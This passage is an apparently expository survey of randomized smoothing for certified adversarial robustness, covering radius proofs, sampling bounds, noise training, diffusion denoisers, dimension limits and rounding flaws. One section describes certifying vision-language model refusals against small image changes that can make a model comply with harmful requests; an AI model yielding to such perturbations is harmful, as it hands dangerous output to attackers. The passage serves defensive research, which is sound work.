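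The boundary of S lies σΦ⁻¹(p) ahead of x, so it lies σΦ⁻¹(p) − ‖δ‖ ahead of x + δ. The smallest possible probability of A after the shift is therefore Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − ‖δ‖/σ). This is the lower bound already given for the Gaussian average of any function with values between 0 and 1. It exceeds one half exactly when ‖δ‖ is less than σΦ⁻¹(p).

With more labels, the quickest proof uses the earlier result that Φ⁻¹ of a class probability has Lipschitz constant 1/σ. A shift of length ‖δ‖ lowers Φ⁻¹(p_A) by at most ‖δ‖/σ and raises Φ⁻¹(p_B) by at most that much. The gap between them therefore cannot close until ‖δ‖ reaches R, which is half the original gap times σ. Cohen and colleagues proved the theorem with half-spaces and later added a note about this alternative proof.

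### How tight the radius is

No method that uses only the class probabilities at x can certify a radius larger than R. For every shift longer than R, Cohen and colleagues construct a base classifier with the same p_A and p_B whose smoothed version does not return A after the shift. With two labels, this is the half-space classifier from the proof. The construction works in every direction, so the shifts that can be certified from the class probabilities alone form exactly a ball of radius R.

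A particular smoothed classifier may be much more robust than R indicates. Suppose σ = 1 and a classifier of one number returns "low" between −0.613 and 0.613 and "high" everywhere else. At x = 0, "high" has probability 0.54, which gives a certified radius of 0.1. But at any other x, the noisy input falls between those two numbers even less often, so the smoothed classifier returns "high" at every input. Cohen and colleagues use classifiers of this form to show that R can be arbitrarily small while the true radius is infinite. But if the base classifier has two labels and a flat boundary, smoothing leaves every label unchanged and R equals the distance to the boundary.

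The two-input program falls between these cases. It returns "inside" when both inputs are positive. At (1, 1) with σ = 1, the class probability of "inside" is Φ(1)² ≈ 0.708, and the certified radius is Φ⁻¹(0.708) ≈ 0.55. The nearest point on the smoothed boundary, about (0.545, 0.545), is 0.64 away. The certified radius is smaller because it must also hold for a classifier with a single flat boundary 0.55 away, which would give the same probability. The program's "outside" region lies beyond two edges at right angles, so no single shift moves directly toward both.

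The original program keeps its label within distance 1 of (1, 1), which is farther than the smoothed classifier does. One can read this distance from two lines of code, but nobody can read it from a large neural network. The certificate is attractive there because it requires only the class probabilities.

The plain Lipschitz constant from earlier, 0.40/σ, also gives a radius. A class probability p stays above one half at any distance less than (p − ½)σ√(2π) from the input.

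| Class probability | Radius from the plain constant | Certified radius R |
|---|---|---|
| 0.708 | 0.52σ | 0.55σ |
| 0.99 | 1.23σ | 2.33σ |
| 0.999 | 1.25σ | 3.09σ |

The plain constant can never certify more than 1.25σ, however high the probability.

### Certifying from samples

Cohen and colleagues estimate the class probabilities by random sampling. In most of their experiments the procedure was as follows:

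1. Run the base classifier on 100 noisy copies of the input and note the most common label.
2. Run it on 100,000 new noisy copies and count how often it returns that label.
3. From this count, compute a lower bound on the label's class probability that is correct with probability at least 99.9%.
4. If the bound is not above one half, abstain. Otherwise return the label and the radius σΦ⁻¹(bound).

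The second sample has to be new. If two labels were tied, one would still usually lead in the first sample by chance, and reusing that sample would count that chance lead as evidence. A wrong guess in the first step is usually harmless, because the bound for a label without a majority will almost always fall below one half.

The lower bound comes from the Clopper–Pearson interval, which is calculated exactly from the binomial distribution. If the label appears k times in n copies, the bound is the class probability at which the chance of k or more appearances is exactly α, the permitted error rate (here 0.001). The bound is valid for any sample size, whereas a normal approximation could fail for probabilities close to 1.

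Step 4 assigns all the remaining probability to one rival label. The procedure therefore abstains in the example with probabilities of 0.45 and 0.20, although the theorem gives a positive radius. Cohen and colleagues observed that most of the remaining probability usually goes to a single rival, so the simplification has little effect.

The error rate refers to the random noise drawn during certification. For any one input, the procedure returns a radius that is too large with probability at most 0.001, whatever an adversary does later. A few certificates in a large test set may therefore be false, so researchers report an approximate certified accuracy. Cohen and colleagues derive a correction that, for a result of 49% on 500 images, gives 99.9% confidence that at least 48% of those images have the stated robustness.

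Classifying an image without certifying it takes much less time. A separate procedure draws perhaps 100 noisy copies and returns the most common label, but abstains if that label's lead over the runner-up could be due to chance. On ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, this took 0.15 seconds per image in 2019, while a certificate took 110 seconds. The procedure abstained on 12% of the images with 100 copies and on 1% with 10,000 copies.

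The certificate describes the ideal classifier g, whose class probabilities are exact, but the prediction procedure must estimate g's label from a sample. An adversary can still make a change slightly shorter than R that brings the leading label's probability down to just over one half. The label of g stays the same, but a small sample can no longer identify it, so the procedure will often abstain, although it will return a wrong label no more often than the permitted error rate.

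### The ceiling on the radius

Even if all n noisy copies receive the same label, the class probability might be slightly below 1. The exact lower bound in this case is α^(1/n), so no certified radius can exceed

$$\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}\!\left(\alpha^{1/n}\right).$$

The table shows this ceiling for α = 0.001 and the radius for the two-input program at (1, 1), assuming the sample contains the expected share of "inside" labels.

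| Noisy copies | Radius at (1, 1), σ = 1 | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.13 | 1.50σ |
| 1,000 | 0.42 | 2.46σ |
| 10,000 | 0.51 | 3.20σ |
| 100,000 | 0.53 | 3.81σ |
| No limit | 0.55 | None |

Each tenfold increase in computation raises the largest certifiable radius by less than the previous increase did. Cohen and colleagues state that certifying a radius of 4σ takes roughly 100,000 noisy copies, but the formula gives about 220,000.

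The ceiling is most restrictive at small widths. At (1, 1) with σ = 0.1, the exact class probabilities would give a radius of 0.99, nearly the full distance to the original program's boundary, but with 100,000 copies the procedure can certify only 0.38. Certifying a radius of 3 with 100,000 copies requires a σ of at least 0.79, even if the base classifier makes no mistakes.

### Training the base classifier on noise

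The theorem holds for every base classifier, but the radius is large only if the base classifier recognises the input under heavy noise. An ordinary network is not trained on such images. *Denoised Smoothing* (Salman, Sun and colleagues, 2020) applied smoothing to a standard ImageNet network without preparing it for noise and obtained a certified accuracy of 4% at radius 0.5.

Cohen and colleagues followed Lecuyer's group in adding Gaussian noise to the training images, with the same σ as in certification. Training usually minimises the negative logarithm of the network's score for the correct label. The average of this loss over noisy copies of an image is at least the loss computed from the average score. Reducing the average loss therefore lowers an upper limit on the loss from the average score, and pushes up the average score under noise. With noise training, certified accuracy on ImageNet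 at radius 0.5 reached 49% in 2019, up from 16% for PixelDP.

Later that year, Salman and colleagues raised the figure to 56% through adversarial training, which means searching for adversarial examples during training and teaching the network to label them correctly. At each step, they attack the smoothed classifier by looking for a small change to the image that lowers the average score of the correct label, estimated from at most eight noisy copies. They then train the base classifier on noisy versions of the changed image.

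The order of averaging and taking logarithms matters for this attack. Suppose two noisy copies give the correct label scores of 0.9 and 0.1. The average score is 0.5, with a loss of 0.69, while the average of the two separate losses is 1.20. If an attack lowers the second score from 0.1 to 0.001, the average loss nearly triples, to 3.5, but the average score falls only to 0.45. An attack on the average loss can therefore raise it greatly by worsening copies that are already misclassified. Cohen and colleagues had tried attacking the average loss and found it ineffective.

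A search for adversarial examples may miss some, so it cannot by itself prove that a classifier is robust. The certificate is valid however the base classifier was trained. Salman and colleagues also found that ordinary adversarial training, which attacks the base classifier directly, led to noticeably lower certified accuracy.

### Removing the noise first

Retraining a large classifier for every noise level takes a lot of computation, and users of a commercial service cannot retrain its classifier. Salman, Sun and colleagues instead placed a denoiser, a network that removes noise from images, in front of an unchanged classifier. The theorem applies with the denoiser and classifier together as the base classifier. A poor denoiser lowers the probability of the top class and so shortens the certified radius, but it cannot make a certificate false.

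The denoiser only has to remove the Gaussian noise that the procedure adds. Earlier defences had tried to remove the adversary's change, and stronger attacks defeated them. On CIFAR-10, denoisers trained to preserve the classifier's label worked better than those trained only to reproduce the clean image. With a denoiser, the standard ImageNet network's certified accuracy at radius 0.5 rose from 4% to 33%, or to 31% when the researchers trained the denoiser without access to the classifier's internals. They also applied the method to image-recognition services from Microsoft, Google, Amazon and Clarifai, which they could only query.

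Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2022), in *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!*, used a ready-made denoiser. Diffusion models, which generate images, learn to remove Gaussian noise of many different strengths. At stage t, such a model expects an image of the form

$$\sqrt{a_t}\;x+\sqrt{1-a_t}\;\eta ,$$

where η is Gaussian noise with standard deviation 1 and a_t is a number between 0 and 1 that falls as the noise gets stronger. Smoothing produces x plus noise of width σ. Multiplying this by √a_t gives the expected form, provided that one chooses the stage at which σ² = (1 − a_t)/a_t. The same diffusion model therefore serves for every σ, whereas the 2020 method needed a separate denoiser for each.

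To generate an image, a diffusion model removes noise in hundreds of small steps and adds a little fresh noise at each one. Carlini and colleagues instead had the model estimate the clean image in a single step, which takes much less computation and also gave the classifier more accurate inputs. They suggest that all the available information about the original image is present at the first step, so the noise added in later steps can only destroy some of it.

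Without further training, this combination reached a certified accuracy of 71.1% at radius 0.5 on 1,000 ImageNet images, 14 percentage points above the previous best. The diffusion model had 552 million parameters and the classifier 305 million, and the training data included extra images. Earlier methods mostly used much smaller networks, so the denoiser probably accounts for only part of the gain. Results on CIFAR-10 support this. Carlini and colleagues reached a certified accuracy of 65.5% at radius 0.5 with a large classifier that they had also trained on denoised images. With a smaller network of the kind used in 2019, the same method reached 57.0%, less than the 63.4% that adversarial training had achieved with such a network and extra data.

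At radius 3 on ImageNet, diffusion denoising certified only 13.1%, while the best earlier method reached 23.4%. In *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift*, Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues (2025) attribute this gap to a mismatch between the denoised images and those the classifier learned from. The denoised image equals the original plus σ times the error in the model's estimate of the noise, so the mismatch is a problem when σ is large. For each training image, the researchers search for noise that the denoiser handles especially badly and train the classifier on the result.

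| Work | Preparation for noise | Radius 0.5 | Radius 2 | Radius 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cohen and colleagues, 2019 | Noisy training images | 49% | 19% | 12% |
| Salman and colleagues, 2019 | Adversarial training | 56% | 28% | 20% |
| Carlini and colleagues, 2022 | Diffusion denoiser | 71.1% | 29.5% | 13.1% |
| Hedayatnia and colleagues, 2025 | Diffusion denoiser, training on hard noise | 74% | 40% | 29% |

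The figures in the last row come from only 100 images, so each has a standard error of four or five percentage points. The rise from 71.1% to 74% could easily be chance, and the two teams also used different classifiers. The improvement at radius 3 is too large to be chance. In their own comparison, Hedayatnia and colleagues tested a classifier trained on ordinary denoised images, which reached 68% at radius 0.5 and 22% at radius 3.

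Several other projects built on diffusion denoising. Certification runs thousands of noisy copies of an image through two large networks, the denoiser and the classifier. *Robust Representation Consistency Model via Contrastive Denoising* (2025) reduces this computation by training one network to do both jobs in a single pass. *Adversarial Robustification via Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2024) uses text-to-image generators as denoisers for CLIP, a model that sorts images into categories described in words. This method needs none of the classifier's training data. *Dual Randomized Smoothing* (2025) chooses σ separately for each image, because a small σ gives better accuracy at small radii but only a large σ can certify large ones. The theorem assumes the same σ at x and at every shifted input, so the choice of σ must also be robust to those shifts.

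*Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) reports far higher figures on CIFAR-10. It measures a change to an input as the sum of the absolute changes to its values, and it smooths with other kinds of noise. With Laplace noise, its certified accuracy falls only from 84.3% at radius 0.5 to 76.1% at radius 3, while the best earlier Laplace results it lists fall from 60.4% to 7.1%. The method saves time by treating the network as approximately linear near each input and calculating the effect of noise with a formula. Without a bound on the error from this approximation, the formula could overstate a class probability, so these figures are not directly comparable with those that rest on an exact binomial bound.

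### Models that answer in text

A model that writes sentences almost never gives exactly the same answer twice, so counting identical answers would be useless. In *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models*, Seferis, Wu and colleagues (2025) add a second model that sorts the answers into a few classes. They study models that reply in text to an image and a written prompt. Researchers had shown that a small change to the image can make such a model comply with a harmful request it would otherwise refuse.

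To certify a refusal, Seferis and colleagues keep the prompt fixed, add noise to the image, collect the answers, and have the second model label each one "harmful" or "harmless". The two models together form a classifier with two labels, so the original theorem applies. If "harmless" has probability p, it remains the majority label for every change to the image shorter than σΦ⁻¹(p). The smoothed system returns only this label, not the text of an answer. For uses that require an answer, Seferis and colleagues propose treating each command to a robot as a class, or grouping answers with the same meaning.

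They tested the open model LLaVA 1.6 with σ = 0.5 and used Gemma 2 to label the answers. The average certified radius was similar to that of image classifiers. Some prompts received no certificate because the noisy images led mostly to harmful answers. The average radius with 100 noisy copies was about half the radius with 10,000, in line with the ceilings of 1.50σ and 3.20σ given above. On four graphics processors, a certificate took 2.8 seconds with 100 copies and about 38 seconds with 1,000.

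The second model can make mistakes. Seferis and colleagues assume that it mislabels answers of both kinds at the same rate e. If the true probability of a harmless answer is p, the measured probability is

$$q=p(1-e)+(1-p)e ,$$

which can be solved for p. When q is above one half and e is below one half, p is at least as large as q, so the certificate holds even if e is unknown. Errors in one direction break this result. Suppose that only 40% of the answers are harmless, and the second model passes 30% of the harmful ones as harmless but makes no other mistakes. It then labels 58% of the answers harmless, and the procedure could certify "harmless" although most answers are harmful. Without the assumption, the certificate guarantees only that the second model's majority verdict stays the same.

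*Feature-Space Smoothing* smooths the part of the model that turns an image into a list of numerical features, which avoids having to sort answers. It proves a lower bound on the similarity between the features of the original image and those of the changed image. This guarantee extends to a label only if feature similarity determines the label.

*Traffic-Aware Randomized Smoothing for LLM-Based Network Intrusion Detection* (2026) applies smoothing to language models that detect attacks in network traffic, adding noise to features of the traffic. It uses 200 noisy copies and σ = 0.25, so at an error rate of 0.001 no certified radius can exceed 0.46. In its tests, the share of inputs that withstood actual attacks was always higher than the certified accuracy, by up to 30 percentage points. The paper attributes the difference to the small number of copies. Another possible reason is that the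 attacks were weak, since they were designed against a different model.

The image certificates do not cover changes to the wording of a prompt. One can add Gaussian noise to the lists of numbers that a language model uses to represent words, but a given distance between these lists does not correspond to a fixed number of changed words or letters. Seferis and colleagues describe choosing a suitable noise distribution for text as an open problem.

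## What smoothing costs a classifier

A certificate covers the smoothed classifier, which mislabels some inputs that the base classifier labels correctly. The certificate also gives little protection against small changes to every pixel at once. Computing it takes many runs of the network, and careless rounding in the software can make it false.

### Regions that shrink

At the point (0.3, 0.3), the two-input program returns "inside", but with σ = 1 the class probability of "inside" is only about 0.38. The smoothed classifier therefore returns "outside", and the theorem guarantees that it does so everywhere within 0.30 of this point. The certificate proves that the label is constant, but not that it is correct. Reducing σ to 0.5 corrects the label, though the certified radius is only 0.03. With σ = 0.1, the radius is 0.28, nearly the full distance to the original boundary.

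Smoothing shrinks the region where both inputs are positive because the region is convex, meaning it contains the straight line between any two of its points. One can draw a flat boundary through any point outside a convex region or on its edge so that the whole region lies on one side. Noise centred on that point lands on each side with probability one half, so it lands in the region with probability at most one half. With two labels, smoothing therefore never enlarges a convex region, and it shrinks every convex region except a half-space.

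Mohapatra, Ko and colleagues (2020) prove in *Hidden Cost of Randomized Smoothing* that when smoothing shrinks a cone-shaped region, the tip recedes in proportion to σ. The tip of the positive quadrant, a two-dimensional cone, moves from (0, 0) to about (0.545σ, 0.545σ), a distance of 0.77σ. The tip recedes much further in high dimensions, because a noise vector in d dimensions has a typical length of σ√d. In a cone whose sides make an angle of 45° with its axis, a point on the axis must be about σ√d from the tip for half its noisy copies to stay inside. For a CIFAR-10 image, which has 3,072 colour values, that is about 55σ.

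Smoothing can make a bounded region disappear. With two labels, the smoothed classifier never returns the label of a ball of radius 1 once σ exceeds 0.65 in three dimensions or 0.14 in fifty.

Mohapatra and colleagues apply this to images. If colour values run from 0 to 1, a ball of radius √d/2 around uniform mid-grey contains every possible image. They conclude that if a label's region lies inside this ball, no image can receive a certificate for that label once σ reaches 0.71, regardless of the number of pixels. But the ImageNet classifier of Cohen and colleagues still gives 44% of test images the correct label by a clear majority at σ = 1. The regions of its base classifier must therefore extend far beyond the range of real images. Training on noisy images extends the regions in this way, since most noisy copies lie outside that range.

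### Lost accuracy, and which classes lose it

Training on noisy images does not recover all the accuracy lost to smoothing. As σ rises from 0.25 to 1, the accuracy of Cohen and colleagues' smoothed classifier on unaltered images falls from 67% to 44% on ImageNet and from 77% to 47% on CIFAR-10. A user with 100,000 noisy copies of an image cannot certify a radius above 3.81σ, so certifying larger radii requires a larger σ and therefore lower accuracy.

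| σ | Unaltered images | Radius 0.5 | Radius 1 | Radius 1.5 | Radius 2 | Radius 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 67% | 49% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.5 | 57% | 46% | 37% | 29% | 0% | 0% |
| 1 | 44% | 38% | 33% | 26% | 19% | 12% |

Researchers usually report the best figure in each column, here 67%, 49%, 37%, 29%, 19% and 12%, but no single classifier achieves all of these.

Smoothing also lowers accuracy more on some classes than on others. Mohapatra and colleagues smoothed a CIFAR-10 network that had not been trained on noise. At σ = 0.5, its accuracy was zero on more than three quarters of the classes and 98% on one. Training on noise narrowed the gap, but the smoothed classifier still recognised only 67% of cats compared with 92% of automobiles at σ = 0.12, and 22% of cats compared with 68% of ships at σ = 1. *Intriguing Properties of Input-dependent Randomized Smoothing* (2021)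 calls this "a serious fairness issue" that researchers need to address before the method is ready for full practical use.

Noise training can itself create a gap, as Mohapatra and colleagues show with a family of one-dimensional examples. Suppose that all dogs lie at 0, while 80% of cats lie at −1 and the other 20% at 10. Without noise, a classifier can separate them perfectly. When we add noise with σ = 20 to the training data, the distant cats pull the cats' average position to the right of the dogs, and the best classifier for the noisy data returns "dog" everywhere between about −80 and 8. The smoothed classifier then mislabels the 80% of cats at −1, although its base classifier is the best one for noisy data.

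At σ = 0.5, increasing the number of noisy copies of each training image to ten raised the accuracy on the worst CIFAR-10 class from 46% to 51%, but increasing it to fifty lowered the accuracy to zero. Mohapatra and colleagues recommend avoiding large σ and adapting the training noise to the shape of the data.

Diffusion denoisers have since recovered much of the lost accuracy, and *Dual Randomized Smoothing* (2025) adds less noise to images that need little. With either method, smoothing still shrinks any convex decision region of the base classifier. A better base classifier helps because its regions are larger to begin with. Overall accuracy does not show whether the accuracy gap between cats and ships has also narrowed.

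### Small changes to every pixel

The certified radius limits the length of a change, which researchers call its ℓ2 norm. Many attacks instead limit how far any single colour value may move, which is the ℓ∞ norm. Both belong to a family,

$$\|\delta\|_p=\Big(\sum_{i=1}^d|\delta_i|^p\Big)^{1/p},$$

in which p = 2 gives the length and the limit p → ∞ gives the largest single change.

Changing each of an input's d values by t produces a change of length t√d, so a certified radius R covers such a change only if t is at most R/√d. An ImageNet photograph has 150,528 values, so √d is about 388. A radius of 0.5 therefore covers a change of about 0.0013 to every value, or about a third of one level on the usual scale from 0 to 255.

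A standard attack changes every pixel value by up to 8 levels. On ImageNet, such a change can have a length of up to 12.2. Even with a class probability of 0.99, certifying a radius of 12.2 requires noise with σ = 5.2, about five times the full range from black to white.

In February 2020, three groups independently published results that limit how much other noise distributions can improve on the Gaussian.

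Kumar, Levine and colleagues (2020), in *Curse of Dimensionality on Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Robustness*, assume that the noise on each value is independent and has the same symmetric, continuous distribution. They consider a base classifier that looks only at the sum of all the values. The noise in that sum has standard deviation σ√d, while moving every value by t shifts the sum by td. A shift of roughly σ/√d per value is therefore enough to change the label. For two labels with probabilities p and 1 − p, the largest ℓ∞ radius that any such noise can certify is at most

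$$\frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{2d\,(1-p)}} .$$

At p = 0.99 this equals 7.1σ/√d, about three times the radius of 2.33σ/√d certified with Gaussian noise. Other distributions can give much smaller radii. With noise spread uniformly between two limits, the ℓ∞ radius is less than 3.5σ/d, so it shrinks as 1/d instead of 1/√d.

*Random Smoothing Might be Unable to Certify $\ell_\infty$ Robustness for High-Dimensional Images* (Blum, Dick and colleagues, 2020) drops the assumption of independence. It requires that, for every base classifier, no change of up to t per value may alter the leading label whenever that label is ahead by more than some margin. The noise distribution must then look much the same after any such shift, since otherwise some base classifier could distinguish the shifted noise from the original. To hide a shift of length t√d, the noise needs a spread of about that size in the direction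 of the shift. Shifts of about this length are possible in at least d/2 mutually perpendicular directions. Adding up the spread over these directions shows that the variance of the noise on almost every pixel must grow in proportion to d.

However, the constant in the proof is small. For ImageNet, 8 levels and a margin of 0.5, the proof requires an average noise level of only about 0.6, which is within the range used in experiments. Gaussian noise would need σ = 18 for the same guarantee. The theorem therefore shows how the required noise grows, but it does not rule out a better noise distribution for images of today's size. Blum and colleagues nevertheless conclude that certifying a length and dividing by √d is almost the best that smoothing can do against ℓ∞ attacks.

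The broadest result comes from Yang, Duan and colleagues (2020), in *Randomized Smoothing of All Shapes and Sizes*. They allow any noise distribution, including one that changes arbitrarily from input to input, and make two demands:

- For every base classifier, if a label has a class probability of at least ½ + s at x, it must have at least ½ at every input within distance r of x.
- For any two inputs at least 1 apart, there must be some base classifier whose class probabilities at the two inputs differ by at least a fixed amount.

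The second requirement rules out noise so wide that the smoothed classifier becomes useless. If s is small compared with that fixed amount, r is at most a constant divided by √d for ℓ∞ attacks, and at most a constant for ℓ2 attacks. Gaussian noise achieves both rates. The proof treats smoothing as a map from inputs to probability distributions and uses a theorem about how much such a map must distort distances.

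The second demand, which Yang and colleagues call very mild, is stronger than it sounds for the ℓ∞ norm. Two photographs are a distance of 1 apart even if they differ only in one colour value, which is 0 in one and 1 in the other. The noise must therefore preserve information about single pixels, which an image classifier seldom needs.

### Two ways around the dimension limits

Cohen and colleagues had already described a case in which σ can grow with the number of pixels. A smoothed classifier for small images can be applied to images with twice the height and width by first averaging each two-by-two block of pixels. Averaging halves the standard deviation of the noise, so σ can be twice as large without changing any class probability. The certified radius then doubles, as does √d, so the guarantee for each pixel stays the same. This does not contradict the theorem of Yang and colleagues,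 because the wider noise destroys information about single pixels.

By this argument, higher resolution need not weaken the guarantee, but it does not strengthen it either. For 32 × 32 images, withstanding changes of up to 8 levels in every value requires a radius of 1.74. Cohen and colleagues certified only 14% of CIFAR-10 images at the smaller radius of 1.5. Averaging larger images down to 32 × 32 before applying such a classifier would leave this percentage unchanged.

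The same point affects a bound on the ℓ2 radius itself. *Mitigating the Curse of Dimensionality for Certified Robustness via Dual Randomized Smoothing* (2024), which proposes a different method from the 2025 work with a similar name, takes the bound from Wu and colleagues. It applies to any continuous noise distribution that is symmetric about the origin:

$$R<\frac{5}{\sqrt d}\,\Psi^{-1}\!\left(\frac{p}{1-5\times10^{-7}}\right),$$

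where p is the largest class probability and Ψ⁻¹(q) is the length that a noise vector stays below with probability q. The factor 1/√d suggests that the radius must shrink as images get larger. But for Gaussian noise, Ψ⁻¹ is about σ√d, so the bound is roughly 5σ in any high dimension. It falls only if the total length of the noise stays fixed while the number of pixels grows.

A second way around the limits is to measure more than the class probabilities. Suppose a label has a class probability of 0.6. The worst base classifier consistent with that probability has a flat boundary only 0.25σ from the input, so it mislabels many copies with unusually short noise vectors. If a second sample of short noise vectors produces no mistakes, the real base classifier cannot be this worst case, and the guarantee can be stronger.

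Li, Zhang and colleagues developed this idea in *Double Sampling Randomized Smoothing* (2022). They assume that the base classifier makes no mistakes on some fixed share of the shortest noise vectors. Under this assumption, they prove a radius of at least 0.02σ√d for large enough d, which is 7.8σ for d = 150,528. This gives an ℓ∞ radius that does not shrink with dimension.

The result requires a special noise distribution. The lengths of Gaussian noise vectors cluster tightly around σ√d, so vectors much shorter than that are rare. Li and colleagues use noise whose density also contains the factor ‖ε‖⁻²ᵏ, with k slightly below d/2, which makes short vectors much more common. They prove that, under their assumption, no certification method can achieve a radius proportional to √d without such a distribution.

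Sampling removes most of this advantage. No finite sample can prove that a classifier never makes mistakes on short noise vectors, and even a tiny allowance for undetected mistakes quickly suppresses the growth with √d. Li and colleagues divided 100,000 noisy copies equally between the two distributions. On ImageNet at radius 2, certified accuracy rose from 13.7% to 18.7% for a network with ordinary noise training, and from 19.1% to 22.6% with a better training method. They acknowledge that Gaussian noise with strong training and the standard certificate does as well as their method or slightly better.

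*Effects of Exponential Gaussian Distribution on (Double Sampling) Randomized Smoothing* (2024) tried a wider family of noise distributions with double sampling. It improved the constant in the bound and raised certified accuracy on ImageNet by up to 6.4% over the baseline.

Yang and colleagues mention an earlier algorithm that gets even more information from the base classifier, but it is about 100 times slower than methods that use only the class probabilities. They also leave open whether their limit holds for methods that consider many labels together, since current certificates compare only the two most likely labels. Double sampling has weakened the dimension limit in theory and has brought modest gains in practice.

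### The price of a certificate

At the usual error rate of 0.001, a service that issued a million certificates could issue up to a thousand false ones. Lowering the permitted rate to one in a million reduces this risk and, with 100,000 noisy copies, shrinks the largest certifiable radius only from 3.81σ to 3.64σ. In the tests of Cohen and colleagues, certified accuracy also depended little on the error rate.

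The computation is a bigger burden. In 2019, certifying one image took 15 seconds on CIFAR-10 and 110 seconds on ImageNet. At the ImageNet speed, one graphics processor would need about two months to certify 50,000 photographs. Cohen and colleagues certified 500, so their percentages have a standard error of about two percentage points.

Even a prediction without a certificate takes about a hundred runs of the network instead of one. On ImageNet with σ = 0.25, the smoothed classifier was right on 65% of images when it used 100 noisy copies of each image and on 69% when it used 10,000. The difference is small because, with 100 copies, it abstained mostly on images it would have got wrong anyway.

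Recent work such as *Robust Representation Consistency Model via Contrastive Denoising* (2025) has mainly reduced the computation needed for each run, but a strict guarantee at large radii still needs as many copies as before.

### When rounding makes a certificate false

The theorem assumes that the noise can be any real number, but a computer stores only finitely many digits. Suppose the software draws noise with three decimal places. Noisy copies of the input 0.5 then have at most three decimals, while noisy copies of 0.50004 always have more. A base classifier could return "cat" for numbers with at most three decimals and "dog" for all others. It would label every noisy copy of 0.5 "cat", and the procedure would certify a radius of 3.81σ, although the label changes at a distance of 0.00004.

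Ordinary computer arithmetic rounds in a more complicated way, but the same thing can happen. *Sound Randomized Smoothing in Floating-Point Arithmetics* (Voráček and Hein, 2022) constructs a classifier for which the standard procedure certifies a radius of 1.26, even though an input with a different label lies only 0.8 away. The paper extends the example to produce false certificates on CIFAR-10. An ordinary network's output is unlikely to depend on the last digits of its inputs. The danger is greater if someone who wants a favourable certificate also supplies the base classifier.

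Researchers have come closer to eliminating this loss than any of the others. The repair uses the fact that the theorem holds for any base classifier, including one that begins by rounding its input. Stored images lie on a grid, since each colour value has 256 possible levels. If an input lies on the grid, adding noise and then rounding gives the same result as adding rounded noise. The software therefore only needs to draw whole numbers of grid steps with the correct probabilities, which it can do exactly from fair coin tosses. Voráček and Hein report that this runs at essentially the same speed and gives the same certificates for the standard classifiers they tested.

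### A misleading measure of progress

Many papers summarise a smoothed classifier by its average certified radius, the mean radius over a test set, with mislabelled inputs counted as zero. Measurements by Mohapatra and colleagues on CIFAR-10 show how this average can mislead.

| σ | Accuracy on worst and best class | Average radius, all images | Average radius, correctly labelled images |
|---|---|---|---|
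| 0.12 | 68%, 93% | 0.28 | 0.34 |
| 0.5 | 42%, 82% | 0.51 | 0.80 |
| 1 | 21%, 73% | 0.50 | 1.07 |
| 3 | 1%, 41% | 0.32 | 1.80 |

The classifier with σ = 3 scores better on the average over all images than the one with σ = 0.12, although it correctly labels almost no images in its worst class and fewer than half in its best class. The average over correctly labelled images is even less informative, because it keeps rising as accuracy falls sharply.

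A classifier that ignores its input can score better than all of these. If it always returns "cat", it is right on 10% of CIFAR-10 images, and each of those receives the largest certifiable radius, 3.81σ. The average over all images is then 0.38σ, or 1.14 at σ = 3, and it grows without limit as σ increases. *Average Certified Radius is a Poor Metric for Randomized Smoothing* (Sun, Mao and colleagues, 2024) proves that a trivial classifier can have an arbitrarily large average radius.

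Sun and colleagues also show that the average radius increases more when a classifier improves on images that are already easy. Raising a class probability from 0.99 to 0.999 adds 0.76σ to the radius, while raising it from 0.5 to 0.6 adds only 0.25σ, although the second change turns a tie into a correct label. They exploited this by discarding hard images during training and giving more weight to easy ones, and their network reached the highest average radius reported on CIFAR-10 at the time. They found that earlier training methods that raised the average had likewise made classifiers less robust on hard images. Reporting certified accuracy at several radii for one fixed σ, along with the accuracy on each class, would reveal this trade-off.

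## Using each method on the other's problem

The radius theorem applies to any function that returns a label, including a program. A neural network is a program with branches, so symbolic methods can in principle compute its class probabilities.

### Certifying a program's decision

Cohen and colleagues placed no conditions on the base classifier because they did not know which regularity assumptions modern networks satisfy. Their theorem therefore covers any program with real-valued inputs and a few possible answers, such as a controller that switches a heater on or off. Certification only requires running the program on noisy inputs, so nobody has to read the code, which may contain loops or call other software. A run that crashes or exceeds a time limit can count as one more answer. Noise may produce impossible inputs, such as a negative age, so the program needs a rule for handling them.

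The radius is useful only if most noisy copies get the same answer. Suppose a program rounds x down to a whole number and reports whether the result is even. At x = 0.5 with σ = 0.1, nearly all noisy copies stay between 0 and 1, and the exact class probability gives a radius of 0.49, almost the full distance to the nearest point where the answer changes. With σ = 1, the noise spreads over several whole numbers, so each answer has a probability within 0.005 of one half at every x, and no certified radius exceeds about 0.01. Unlike a network, which can learn to recognise noisy images, a program cannot be retrained if a specification fixes its rule.

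The distance between inputs must also be meaningful. If a controller reads degrees and seconds, its inputs have no natural common scale, though one can divide each by the amount it might plausibly vary. Rescaling does not help with a postcode or an occupation, because their numeric codes have no meaningful order. For such inputs, Lee, Yuan and colleagues (2019), in *Tight Certificates of Adversarial Robustness for Randomly Smoothed Classifiers*, measure distance by the number of values an adversary changes. Their noise keeps each value with probability α and otherwise replaces it with a different permitted value chosen at random.

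For example, suppose that every input is yes or no and α = 0.8. Changing one input multiplies the probability of any particular noisy copy by 4 or by ¼. If the program returns A on a noisy copy with probability p, it returns another answer with probability 1 − p, and changing one input can raise that to at most 4(1 − p). This is below one half if p exceeds 0.875, so the smoothed program still returns A whichever single input changes. With Lee and colleagues' noise, 53.8% of ImageNet images were certified against any change to one colour value, compared with 37.2% with Gaussian noise.

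Finally, the device must run the smoothed program, which means adding noise to its readings, running the decision code perhaps a hundred times and acting on the majority answer. This takes little compute for short code, but the program must separate deciding from acting so that it doesn't, for example, send a payment a hundred times. Smoothing also changes some answers, as it does near the corner of the two-input program's "inside" region, and each change is an error if the specification requires the original answer. A rule with a single threshold avoids this problem, but its certified radius is the distance to the threshold, which can be read from the code. Certification by noise therefore seems most useful for code too complicated to analyse, such as a long simulation that ends in a yes-or-no verdict.

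### Why labels are easier to sample than numbers

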